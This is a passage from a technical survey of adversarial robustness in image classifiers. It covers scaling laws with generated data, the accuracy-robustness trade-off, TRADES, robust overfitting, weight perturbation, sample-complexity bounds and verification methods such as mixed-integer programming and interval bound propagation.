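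In the proof, a function with Lipschitz constant L varies by only about L/√d over most of the input space when d is large. It has to deviate by much more to match a noisy label, and the probability that a given function does so on all n examples is roughly e^(−nd/L²). A family of functions with p weights contains about e^p functions that differ noticeably, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

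The theorem needs several assumptions:

- the labels contain some noise, and the function fits part of it;
- the inputs come from a distribution with the concentration property used in the proof (isoperimetry), such as a bell curve in d dimensions, or from a mixture of such distributions;
- the weights are not astronomically large, and small changes to them have a limited effect on the output, which rules out storing an entire dataset in the digits of a single weight.

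Real images don't fill their input space as evenly as samples from a bell curve. For MNIST, nd is about 47 million, yet a network with 3.3 million weights became fairly robust. This gap doesn't contradict the law, because digits vary in far fewer than 784 independent ways and the relevant d is probably much smaller. But it does make the formula hard to use for choosing a network's size.

The bound also concerns the function's steepest slope anywhere, so a high Lipschitz constant allows adversarial examples near a given image but doesn't prove that any exist. Nor does a low bound guarantee that training will find a smooth function. A network that is trained on each image only once has little opportunity to memorise noise, so the law may not set a minimum size for it.

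### Separating size from data

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and the most successful way to get more has been to generate them. Researchers train a diffusion model, which learns to produce images by removing noise step by step, on those images. They then generate millions of labelled images and mix them with the originals during adversarial training.

RobustBench lists several papers that tested the same method on networks of different sizes, so the effects of size can be compared with and without generated images. In the name WideResNet-34-20, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width relative to a basic network. Each row in the table compares two networks from one paper. Weight counts are approximate.

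| Generated images | Networks compared | Weights (millions) | Best known robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 | 11 and 46 | 51.06 and 58.04 |
| None | ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10 | 11 and 46 | 52.48 and 57.81 |
| None | WideResNet-34-10 and 70-16 | 46 and 267 | 56.26 and 57.61 |
| None | WideResNet-34-20 and 70-16 | 185 and 267 | 56.82 and 57.14 |
| 1 million | WideResNet-28-10 and 70-16 | 36 and 267 | 60.73 and 64.20 |
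| 100 million | WideResNet-28-10 and 70-16 | 36 and 267 | 63.38 and 66.10 |

Without generated images, moving from a small network to a medium-sized one adds five to seven points, but a further sixfold increase in size adds little more than one. Gowal and colleagues reported in 2020 that moving from WideResNet-34-20 to WideResNet-70-16 adds only 0.3 points, but this is weak evidence that size doesn't help, because the larger network has only about 1.4 times as many weights. With generated images, a sevenfold increase from a medium-sized network still adds about three points. Large networks therefore seem to benefit from their size only with enough data.

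In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021), Gowal and colleagues also trained a ResNet-18 network on 100 million generated images, which reached 58.50% robust accuracy. Their three networks had almost the same clean accuracy, between 87.35% and 88.74%, so nearly all of the improvement from 58.50% to 66.10% came from correct predictions that the attack could no longer change.

The quality of the images matters as well as their number. In 2023, a WideResNet-70-16 reached 70.69% robust accuracy with 50 million images from a better diffusion model, compared with 66.10% in 2021 with 100 million images. Other training details also changed between the two results.

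Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, isolated the effect of the data more directly. They trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns the relationships between them, for 1,000 epochs on different mixtures of real and generated images. Accuracy under 40-step PGD was 56.85% with only real images, 73.77% with 90% generated images, and 73.56% with only generated images, so the real images added little once a generator had been trained on them.

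This 17-point difference probably overstates the benefit. The run on real images went through the same 50,000 images 1,000 times, and Wu and colleagues tested the final weights instead of the best ones, so robust overfitting will have lowered that run's result.

### Does width itself help?

Some researchers dispute that making a network wider improves its robustness. They divide robust accuracy into two parts, how often the network is right without an attack and how often its correct answers stay correct under one. Wider networks are right more often without an attack, but they can lose a larger share of their correct answers under one. This was true of the wider of the two CIFAR-10 networks from 2017.

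The argument mainly concerns TRADES, a variant of PGD training. TRADES minimises the loss on the original images plus a constant times a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered images. With the same constant, a wider network reaches a lower loss on the original images but remains more sensitive to small changes in them. Researchers often choose the constant on a small network and reuse it on a large one, which can make the large network look less robust than it could be. Raising the constant as the network gets wider corrects this.

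The objection is therefore more to how people train wide networks than to width. The theoretical part of the argument, which links width to steeper functions, assumes extreme width, as do some of the convergence proofs. The results with 100 million generated images also go against a general rule that width reduces stability. Under attack, the smallest network kept about 67% of its correct answers, compared with 72% and 74% for the two larger ones. However, those networks differ in depth as well as width.

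Robustness also depends on how a network grows, so the number of weights is only a rough measure of the capacity that matters. *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports that deep, narrow networks are more robust than wide, shallow ones that need the same amount of computation, and gives 7 to 3 as the best ratio of depth to width. Other experiments showed that reducing the capacity of the last group of layers can improve robustness.

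### Scaling laws for adversarial training

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, that predicts a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues fitted such formulas to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated images, using TRADES with 10-step PGD, and showed the networks almost every image only once.

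They also varied the quality of the images, using seven generators. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is 0 when these match perfectly. Their main formula for the test loss is

L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′

where N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first term is the loss due to the network's limited size, the second is the loss due to limited data, and E′ is what remains when both are infinite. B′ and E′ depend on image quality. With the fitted constants, the formula becomes

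L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89(1 + FID)^−0.28/D^0.23 + 0.48(1 + FID)^0.16

Lower-quality images raise the last term, which is the loss that scaling cannot remove. They also shrink the second term, because adding more of them lowers the loss less.

The formula predicts that as training computation increases, network size and data should grow at about the same rate. By this standard, the WideResNet-70-16 that had reached 70.69% was too large for its training data. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of training computation for a WideResNet-82-8, which has 79 million weights instead of 267 million, and showed it more images. The smaller network was more robust, reaching 71.59% under AutoAttack.

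With a larger budget, they trained a WideResNet-94-16 with 366 million weights on 500 million samples. These were drawn from 300 million different generated images, with one real image mixed in for every seven generated ones. The network had 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, which was still the highest robust accuracy listed in an April 2026 copy of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for ℓ∞ changes.

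For a network and dataset of this size, and the FID of 1.65 that Bartoldson and colleagues' best generator achieved, the formula gives a size term of about 0.06, a data term of about 0.08, and a remainder of 0.56. They convert loss L to accuracy with a straight line, 1.2575 − 0.7496L, which gives about 74% for the sum of these terms. Doubling the number of weights would add only about 0.7 percentage points, and doubling the number of images about 0.8. With the same data, an infinitely large network would gain only about four points.

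### The forecast ceiling

The formula predicts that an infinitely large network trained on unlimited data would still have a loss of 0.48 if the images were perfect, which corresponds to about 90% accuracy. With images from the best generator in the study, the loss would be 0.56 and the accuracy about 84%. With a similar generator, the formula predicts that reaching roughly 80% would take 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, about 7,000 times as many as the 73.71% network needed. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching about 90% would take 10³⁰ operations even with unlimited perfect data, or around 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best graphics processors of the time.

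The ceiling is much less certain than the short-term predictions because it comes from extending curves far beyond the largest training run. A different formula in the same study gives a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48, which would lower the ceiling to about 87%, and a third method fits a curve with no ceiling. The constants also describe one family of networks and one training method, so better designs could change them. The prediction that smaller networks with more data would do better has firmer support, because Bartoldson and colleagues trained those networks and confirmed it.

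They also tested whether people could exceed 90% accuracy. Three members of the research team classified the 2,629 test images that AutoAttack had made the 73.71% network misclassify, first in their altered form and then in their original form. Their accuracy was about 64% on the altered images, around 25 percentage points lower than on the originals. Assuming they would classify all the other altered images correctly, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%.

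Some attacks changed what the picture seemed to show. The researchers judged 727 of the altered images invalid, meaning that people could not reliably recognise the original object. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human participants chose the same wrong class, such as a dog where the original showed a horse. So at ε = 8, the ℓ∞ ball sometimes contains images whose original label is no longer reasonable. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

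The human estimate and the forecast ceiling are both about 90%, but this could be a coincidence. The attack targeted the network, not the participants, so the human figure doesn't measure accuracy under the worst possible attack on people, and it depends on which network produced the images. The sample was also small and unusual, with three participants from the research team, and a network might detect traces of the original object that people miss. The study gives good reason to doubt that 100% is a sensible target for this benchmark, but it doesn't establish that the limit is 90%.

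### Newer networks and larger datasets

In 2025, Wu and colleagues beat the WideResNet record with a vision transformer that reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% clean accuracy. RobustBench's April 2026 ranking did not include the model. Their results can also be used to compare a larger network with longer training.

| Network | Training epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
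|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/2 (base size) | 2,000 | 94.35 | 71.31 |
| ViT-L/2 (large) | 2,000 | 94.75 | 72.17 |
| ViT-B/2 | 6,000 | 94.92 | 72.52 |
| ViT-L/2 | 10,000 | 95.76 | 74.97 |

Each training step takes about 3.3 times as long for the large network, so the runs in the second and third rows used similar amounts of computation. Training the smaller network for longer gained 1.2 points and using the larger one gained 0.9, while doing both gave the best result. The difference between the two gains is small, but it is consistent with the scaling laws, which favour more training over a bigger network at this budget.

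The choice of optimiser mattered more than either. The base transformer reached 75.06% clean accuracy with stochastic gradient descent, the usual method for WideResNets, and 94.35% with Lion, a newer optimiser. Earlier failures to make transformers robust on small datasets may therefore have been due as much to training methods and a lack of data as to network design.

*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) increased both network size and data much further on ImageNet, where the usual budget is ε = 4. Its largest vision transformer had a billion weights, five times as many as the largest earlier adversarially trained network, and was trained on more than a billion web images. It reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. The 30 ImageNet networks that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took from RobustBench averaged 46.69%.

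Wang and colleagues made training at this scale practical by doing most of it with weak attacks on small images. They first trained the network on images of 112 by 112 pixels with a single PGD step, then briefly on images of 224 by 224 pixels with three steps. In a test on a smaller transformer, lowering the resolution in the first stage cut the computation by 75% and reduced accuracy under 20-step PGD from 54.5% to 52.5%. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learned to match each altered image to its caption, as encoded by a language encoder with fixed weights.

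Among networks trained only on ℓ∞ changes, the large network also beat the previous records for robustness to changes limited by Euclidean distance (by 14.2 points) and ℓ1 distance (by 12.9 points). But it was trained on far more data and with a new schedule, so the 11.4-point gain can't be attributed to size alone.

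## What does PGD training cost in accuracy and overfitting?

In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, PGD training lowered a wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy on unchanged images from 95.2% to 87.3%. This is a serious drawback in most applications, because few of the images have been altered by an attacker.

Adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training data is scarce. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained networks on subsets of several datasets. With only a few MNIST images, adversarial training raised clean accuracy because the altered images acted as extra training data. The benefit shrank as the subsets grew, and on the full datasets clean accuracy fell as the perturbation budget increased. Adding unaltered images to each batch did not prevent the drop.

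### Features that a robust classifier cannot use

Tsipras and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy may be unavoidable, and they prove that it is for a task they constructed. In this task, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is normally distributed with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

With p = 0.95, d = 900 and η = 0.1, a single weak feature has the right sign only 54% of the time. But the average of all 900 has mean 0.1y and standard deviation 1/30, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. The most accurate classifier therefore relies almost entirely on the weak features.

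An attacker with a budget of ε = 0.2 can shift every weak feature by 0.2 against the label. Their average then has mean −0.1y, and its sign matches the label only 0.1% of the time. The same attack can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, which leaves its sign unchanged. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack, so robustness lowers clean accuracy by about five points.

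Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't avoid this loss of accuracy. Consider an input whose strong feature is +1 and whose weak features average about −0.1. It could be an unaltered example with label −1 and a misleading strong feature (5% of the examples with that label) or an attacked example with label +1 and a correct strong feature (95% of the examples with that label). The classifier cannot tell them apart. If it answers +1 on a share q of such inputs, it gains 0.95q in accuracy under attack but adds 0.05q to its clean error. On all other inputs, the gain is smaller relative to the added error.

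Robust accuracy is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times the clean error rate, or 19 times in this example. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. This limit applies to every classifier if ε is at least 2η, even with unlimited training data.

### Are real classes far enough apart?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) attributes the trade-off to current training methods. The paper reports the ℓ∞ distance between each image and the nearest training image of a different class, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. In CIFAR-10, the smallest distance is 0.212 for training images and 0.220 for test images. The usual perturbation budget is about 0.031, so the balls around images of different classes are far from overlapping. In the MNIST training set, the smallest distance is 0.737, so the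 balls don't overlap even with a budget of 0.3.

If all possible images of different classes are this far apart, a classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest possible image is perfectly accurate and robust. After an attack, a CIFAR-10 image is at most 0.031 from its original and at least 0.212 − 0.031 = 0.181 from every image of another class, so it is still classified correctly. But this rule requires every possible image of each class, and the training set contains only some of them. The training image nearest to a new image may belong to the wrong class.

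The measured distances are also weak evidence that the classes themselves are separate, because points with many random coordinates are almost always far apart, even when their distributions overlap. In a sample of 50,000 points from the task with 900 weak features, the closest two points with different labels would typically be about 3 apart, or 15 times the attacker's budget. Yet no classifier for that task is both highly accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the full distribution. In Bartoldson and colleagues' human study, a few attacks within the usual budget turned one recognisable object into another, which suggests that some CIFAR-10 classes do come close together.

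Yang and colleagues' experiments are stronger evidence against an unavoidable trade-off. On the CIFAR-10 training images, their PGD-trained network had 99.8% clean accuracy and about 93% accuracy under 10-step PGD. On test images, these figures were 83.5% and 43.5%. The network was both accurate and robust on its training images, so its main weakness was generalization. Dropout, which switches off random units during training to reduce overfitting, raised clean test accuracy to 85.2% but left robust accuracy almost unchanged, at 43.1%.

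More data has improved both clean and robust accuracy. The leading network on RobustBench, which trained mostly on generated images, has 93.68% clean accuracy, compared with 87.14% for the MIT group's much less robust network. An ordinary network on the same list has 94.78% clean accuracy, 1.1 points above the leading robust one. But the robust network has about ten times as many weights and trained on far more images, and an ordinary network with the same advantages might also be more accurate.

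Morris and colleagues proved in 2026 that a small budget moves the best decision boundary only a short distance, which gives a limited reason for optimism. They describe Tsipras and colleagues' result as being about linear classifiers, although its proof covers all classifiers. The two results are compatible because moving the boundary a short distance can still affect many examples. In the task with 900 weak features, a shift of 0.2 per feature moves nearly every example across the most accurate classifier's boundary.

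Morris and colleagues' theorem for finite datasets also requires a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of inputs. For CIFAR-10, with 3,072 inputs and the usual budget, that number would have almost 7,000 digits even without the unknown constants, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for training on real images.

### TRADES

If there is a trade-off, a designer may want to control it. The plain min-max loss doesn't allow this, because a single term covers both ordinary errors and those that an attacker causes. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave each kind of error its own term in TRADES, which became the main alternative to PGD training. In its usual form, the objective is

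min over θ of E[ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over δ in S of KL(p(x) ‖ p(x + δ)) ]

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities that the network returns for x. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how much two such lists differ and is zero only when they are identical. The weight β sets how much the penalty for changed outputs counts relative to the loss on original images.

Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the original image and 0.6 after the attack. The first term is −ln 0.9 = 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226. A more cautious network gives the correct class 0.7 in both cases, so its first term is 0.357 and its divergence is zero. With β = 1, the total is 0.332 for the confident network and 0.357 for the cautious one, so training favours the confident one. With β = 6, the confident network's total rises to 1.463, and training favours the cautious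 one.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect of β with an extreme example. They divide a line into intervals of length ε with alternating labels, so an attacker can move any point into an interval with the other label. The classifier that labels every interval correctly has 100% clean and 0% robust accuracy, while one that always predicts +1 has 50% clean and 50% robust accuracy. TRADES approaches the first classifier as β goes to zero and the second as β goes to infinity.

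TRADES uses PGD to find the change to an image that most alters the model's output. The divergence and its gradient are both zero at the original image, so the search starts from that image with a little random noise added. The search doesn't use the correct label, so the second term can also be computed on unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of β and tested it with 20-step PGD.

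| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Each additional point of robust accuracy requires giving up more clean accuracy as β rises. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by about four, while raising it from 1 to 5 adds only six points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by about five. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

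With a wide network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.92% accuracy on clean images and 56.61% under 20-step PGD, where the MIT network reached 47.04%. A version of the method won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, ahead of about 2,000 other submissions. The new objective seemed a large improvement on PGD training.

### Robust overfitting

Most of that improvement came from stopping training early. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the 2017 experiment on CIFAR-10 and tracked test accuracy throughout. They lowered the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. Test accuracy under 10-step PGD peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first reduction, then declined to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on adversarial training images kept falling. In ordinary training, test accuracy usually improves or levels off, so researchers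 had become used to training for as long as possible.

Rice and colleagues called this robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried. The table gives accuracy under PGD for ℓ∞ changes.

| Dataset | ε (0 to 255 scale) | Best during training (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8 | 61.0 | 54.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8 | 48.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1 | 21.4 |
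| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3 | 14.5 |

The final ImageNet figure is uncertain because accuracy varied by about nine points over the last five epochs. On CIFAR-10, the decline was smaller with Euclidean perturbations, from 71.6% to 68.9%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* reports much milder robust overfitting with a perturbation budget of ε = 2 than with ε = 8.

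TRADES also overfits. When Rice and colleagues reproduced it, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at its best point to 49.4% by the end of training. The published TRADES result came from a network saved before this decline, but the usual PGD baseline did not. When they stopped PGD training at its best point, it reached 57.7% with the same network design and attack as TRADES, slightly above the published 56.6% for TRADES. They concluded that early stopping alone could match nearly all recent improvements on PGD training.

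AutoAttack results support this conclusion. RobustBench lists robust accuracy of 53.42% for Rice and colleagues' network and 53.08% for TRADES, although the first network is twice as wide. Both are about nine points above the MIT network.

Choosing when to stop training by test accuracy would inflate the result, so Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 training images and used those to decide. For a ResNet-18, this gave 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% at the best stopping point.

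They also tried several standard remedies for overfitting on the same kind of network. Cutout hides a random patch of each training image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 training images labeled by an ordinary classifier.

| Remedy | Best during training (%) | End of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-out images | 53.3 | 53.1 |
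| Penalty on absolute weights | 51.4 | 47.0 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 53.6 | 44.8 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 |
| Semi-supervised learning | 59.8 | 52.9 |

No remedy for overfitting did better without early stopping than early stopping did alone. Only additional images raised the best result by much. Smoother learning-rate schedules made the decline in accuracy more gradual but did not remove it, and they lowered the peak accuracy.

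Using a smaller network doesn't prevent this overfitting either. Robust accuracy declined late in training at every width Rice and colleagues tested, and the widest networks still had the highest robust accuracy, both at their best point and at the end of training.

### Sharp minima and weight perturbation

One explanation of robust overfitting is that training finds sharp solutions, where small changes in the weights raise the robust loss a lot. In a flat solution, such changes barely raise it. Sharp solutions may generalize worse because they depend on precise weights that suit the training images.

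*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) measured how sensitive the loss is to changes in the weights during PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The sensitivity stayed low until robust accuracy on test images peaked at epoch 103, then rose steadily. By epoch 200, robust accuracy was 84% on training images but only 43% on test images. The paper recomputed the adversarial examples after each change to the weights. Earlier studies had reused examples made for the original weights, which underestimated the loss and hid the pattern.

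Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, found the same relationship using flatness measures that don't depend on the scale of the weights. With scale-dependent measures, multiplying one layer of a ReLU network by 10 and dividing the next by 10 can make the loss look flatter or sharper, even though the output is unchanged. They also found that more robust variants of adversarial training reached flatter solutions.

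Early stopping finds a flat solution but gives up some of what the network could still learn. At around epoch 100, the network had only about 60% robust accuracy on its training images. Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) tries to continue training without the loss becoming sharp. It adds an attack on the weights to the min-max problem:

min over θ of max over v of ρ(θ + v)

where ρ is the robust loss and v is a change to the weights. In each layer, the size of v is at most a fixed fraction of the size of that layer's weights. For each batch, AWP first computes adversarial images, then moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the batch's loss. It computes the training gradient at these worse weights, returns to the original weights, and applies the update there.

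A network trained with AWP has 85.36% clean accuracy and 56.17% under AutoAttack, according to RobustBench. TRADES has 84.92% and 53.08% with a network of the same size, so AWP gained three points of robustness without extra images or a loss of clean accuracy. This is better evidence for the role of sharpness than the measurements alone, because AWP changes the sharpness directly. But AWP also makes the training images harder to fit, which could be part of why it works.

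Another explanation for robust overfitting is that the worst-case loss isn't smooth. *PRBench* (2025) describes a theory by Xiao and colleagues that bounds the gap between training and test loss. For a smooth loss, a small change in the weights causes only a small change in the gradient. Taking the maximum over attacks removes this property, because the gradient can jump by some amount η when a different attack becomes the worst one. The bound then contains an extra term proportional to η. Xiao and colleagues link this term to robust overfitting, but an upper bound can't show that the term causes it.

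Other researchers have blamed robust overfitting on noisy labels or the surrogate loss. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) states that giving the attacker and defender separate objectives eliminates robust overfitting.

### How much more data does robustness need?

Better stopping rules and flatter solutions reduce the gap between training and test robustness but don't close it. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that part of the gap can come from having too little data, which no algorithm can overcome.

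In their main model, the examples of each class follow a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, centred at μ for one class and −μ for the other, with standard deviation σ in every direction. The length of μ is √d, so its entries have a typical size of 1. If σ is at most a certain constant times d^(1/4), a single labelled example (x, y) is enough to reach 99% clean accuracy with a linear classifier whose weights are w = yx.

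With d = 10,000, σ = 5 and entries of μ that are all 1 or −1, the margin y(w·x) on new examples averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of roughly 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each entry of x by up to 0.25 can lower the margin by 0.25‖w‖₁, or about 10,200, which reduces accuracy to around 50%. The noise in w mostly cancels out on an unaltered example, but the attacker can use every noisy entry to lower the margin. Averaging four labelled examples halves the noise in w and nearly halves ‖w‖₁. The attack then lowers the margin by only about 5,400, and robust accuracy rises above 99.9%.

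For budgets between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4, a number of examples proportional to

ε²√d

is enough for 99% robust accuracy. When the noise is at the largest level that still allows learning from one example, every algorithm needs at least about ε²√d/log d examples, up to a constant. With fewer, its expected robust error is close to 50%. For a fixed budget, quadrupling the number of inputs therefore roughly doubles the data needed for robustness, while one example remains enough for clean accuracy.

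The proof of the lower bound uses a single perturbation for each class. From a few examples, a learner gets only a weak estimate of μ. If all its entries are smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract the estimate from examples labelled +1 and add it to those labelled −1. Both classes then look the same given what the learner knows, so it can only guess. Enough data solves the problem in this model, but even unlimited data does not solve it in the model of Tsipras and colleagues.

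How much extra data robustness requires depends on the task. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all +1 or −1, where a classifier that rounds each value can again learn from one example, even under attack. MNIST resembles this case, and adding fixed thresholds to a network reduced the number of MNIST images needed for robustness. On CIFAR-10, thresholds made no noticeable difference. On SVHN, which has over 600,000 training images, clean accuracy levelled off with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

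Theorists have recently looked for conditions under which adversarial training needs less data. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that bounds on robust generalisation unavoidably depend on the input dimension unless the data have extra structure. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues analyse high-dimensional binary classification and conclude that the choice of regularisation matters more as the perturbation budget grows when data are scarce.

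Fitting the training data perfectly need not cause robust overfitting. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves that a two-layer vision transformer can reach almost zero robust loss on its training data and still have a small robust test error, provided the signal is strong enough relative to the noise and the perturbation budget is small enough. As the budget grows, the parts of the network that relate image patches to one another first behave as in ordinary training, then become nearly linear. At still larger budgets, the guarantee fails. Experiments on synthetic and real data matched the predicted conditions, but the proof covers only this two-layer design.

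## Can robustness be proved instead of tested?

A PGD attack can show that a network is vulnerable but not that it is robust, because the highest loss it finds is a lower bound on the worst loss. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example from MNIST at ε = 0.1. A small convolutional network still classified an image of an eight correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten random starts, but an exhaustive search found a change within the same limit that made the network classify it as a two.

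Proving robustness requires an upper bound on the worst-case loss within the ball of allowed changes. In practice, most methods compute lower bounds on the margins, which are the correct class's logit minus each wrong class's logit. If every margin stays positive throughout the ball, no allowed change can make the network misclassify the image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which such a proof succeeds. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the strongest known attack.

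### Exact verification of PGD-trained networks

For a ReLU network, a computer can in principle find the lowest margin exactly. Once we fix which ReLU units return zero, the network is linear, and linear programming can find the lowest margin for that combination. But if k units could return either zero or a positive value, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations. The problem is NP-complete, and all known algorithms take exponential time in the worst case.

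Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, gave each undecided unit a variable a that must be 0 or 1. If the unit's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output y satisfies

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

Setting a = 0 forces y to be 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal z. A standard solver then searches for an allowed image that the network misclassifies, or proves that none exists. Units that cannot switch within the ball don't need this variable, which removes most of the combinations.

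They tested two PGD-trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.1. For one with two hidden layers of 200 units, the solver gave a definite answer for all 10,000 test images. The exact error rate was 9.74%, while PGD had found an error rate of 9.03%, so PGD missed 71 vulnerable images. For the other, a small convolutional network, the solver reached its 20-minute limit on 3% of the images, so the error rate is only known to be between 4.21% and 7.21%. PGD had found 4.10%.

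PGD misses more adversarial examples at larger budgets. On convolutional networks trained with a certified method, the gap between PGD's error rate and the exact error rate was 0.27 percentage points at ε = 0.1, 3.09 at 0.3 and 9.76 at 0.4. The small gap at 0.1 is therefore weak evidence that PGD is accurate at 0.3, the usual budget for MNIST.

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) instead measured the distance to the nearest adversarial example in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. They used Reluplex, another exact verifier, on a network with fewer than 100 hidden units, and looked for the smallest change that would make it misclassify each of ten MNIST images as each of the nine other digits. In 35 of the 90 cases, the verifier finished for both an ordinary and a PGD-trained version of the network. In these cases, PGD training raised the average distance from 0.039 to 0.165,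 a factor of about 4.2. Reluplex doesn't follow gradients, so gradient masking cannot explain the improvement. In seven of the 35 cases, however, the PGD-trained network was easier to fool.

Exact verification soon becomes impractical. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018), Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues trained a small convolutional MNIST network with PGD at ε = 0.1. With up to an hour per image, the verifier proved robustness for only 19 of the first 100 test images. The other 81 were not necessarily vulnerable. Tjeng and colleagues had proved robustness for 92.79% of images on a PGD-trained network of the same design, so similar networks can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

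Sparse weights make verification easier. When Xiao and colleagues penalised large weights and deleted very small ones, the verifier succeeded on 89.13% of images in at most two minutes each. They raised this to 94.33%, close to the network's 95.13% accuracy under PGD, by also removing rarely used units and penalising units that could switch between zero and non-zero output within the ball.

### Interval bound propagation

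Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces the exact search with a fast bound that may be too pessimistic but is never too optimistic. It computes an interval for every unit that contains the unit's value for all allowed images:

1. Each input gets a centre c, its original value, and a radius r, equal to ε.
2. A layer with weights W and biases b turns these into a centre Wc + b and a radius |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights.
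3. The ReLU function acts on both ends of each interval, c − r and c + r.
4. The midpoint and half-width of each new interval become c and r for the next layer.

At the end, IBP compares the lowest possible logit of the correct class with the highest possible logit of every other class.

For example, suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.4, and each can change by up to 0.2. Two hidden units compute max(0, x₁ + x₂) and max(0, x₁ − x₂). The margin is the first unit's output minus the second's, minus 0.1. Before the ReLU, the units have centres of 0.9 and 0.1, and each has a radius of 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. Their intervals are [0.5, 1.3] and [−0.3, 0.5], and the ReLU changes the second to [0, 0.5]. The lower bound on the margin is 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.1 = −0.1, so IBP cannot certify the input.

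In fact, no allowed change can fool this classifier. The sum unit falls to 0.5 only if x₁ drops to 0.3, and the difference unit rises to 0.5 only if x₁ rises to 0.7. IBP treats the units as independent, so its bound combines two changes that cannot happen together. The true lowest margin is 0.3, which the attacker reaches by lowering x₂ to 0.2.

With logistic loss, the true worst loss is 0.554, which a single FGSM step finds, and the IBP bound is 0.744. An error requires a loss above 0.693, so the attack does not cause one and the bound does not rule one out. With a budget of 0.1, the lower bound on the margin becomes 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.3, and IBP certifies the input.

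### Training on the upper bound

IBP bounds can be too loose to be useful on a network trained without IBP. Gowal and colleagues therefore included the bound in training. Their loss is a weighted average of the cross-entropy on the original image and the cross-entropy on the worst logits that the intervals allow. They train on only the original images at first, then gradually raise both the weight on the worst logits and the budget ε. IBP takes less computation than PGD. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 3.5 seconds with IBP, compared with 8.5 for training with 7-step PGD and 1.5 for ordinary training.

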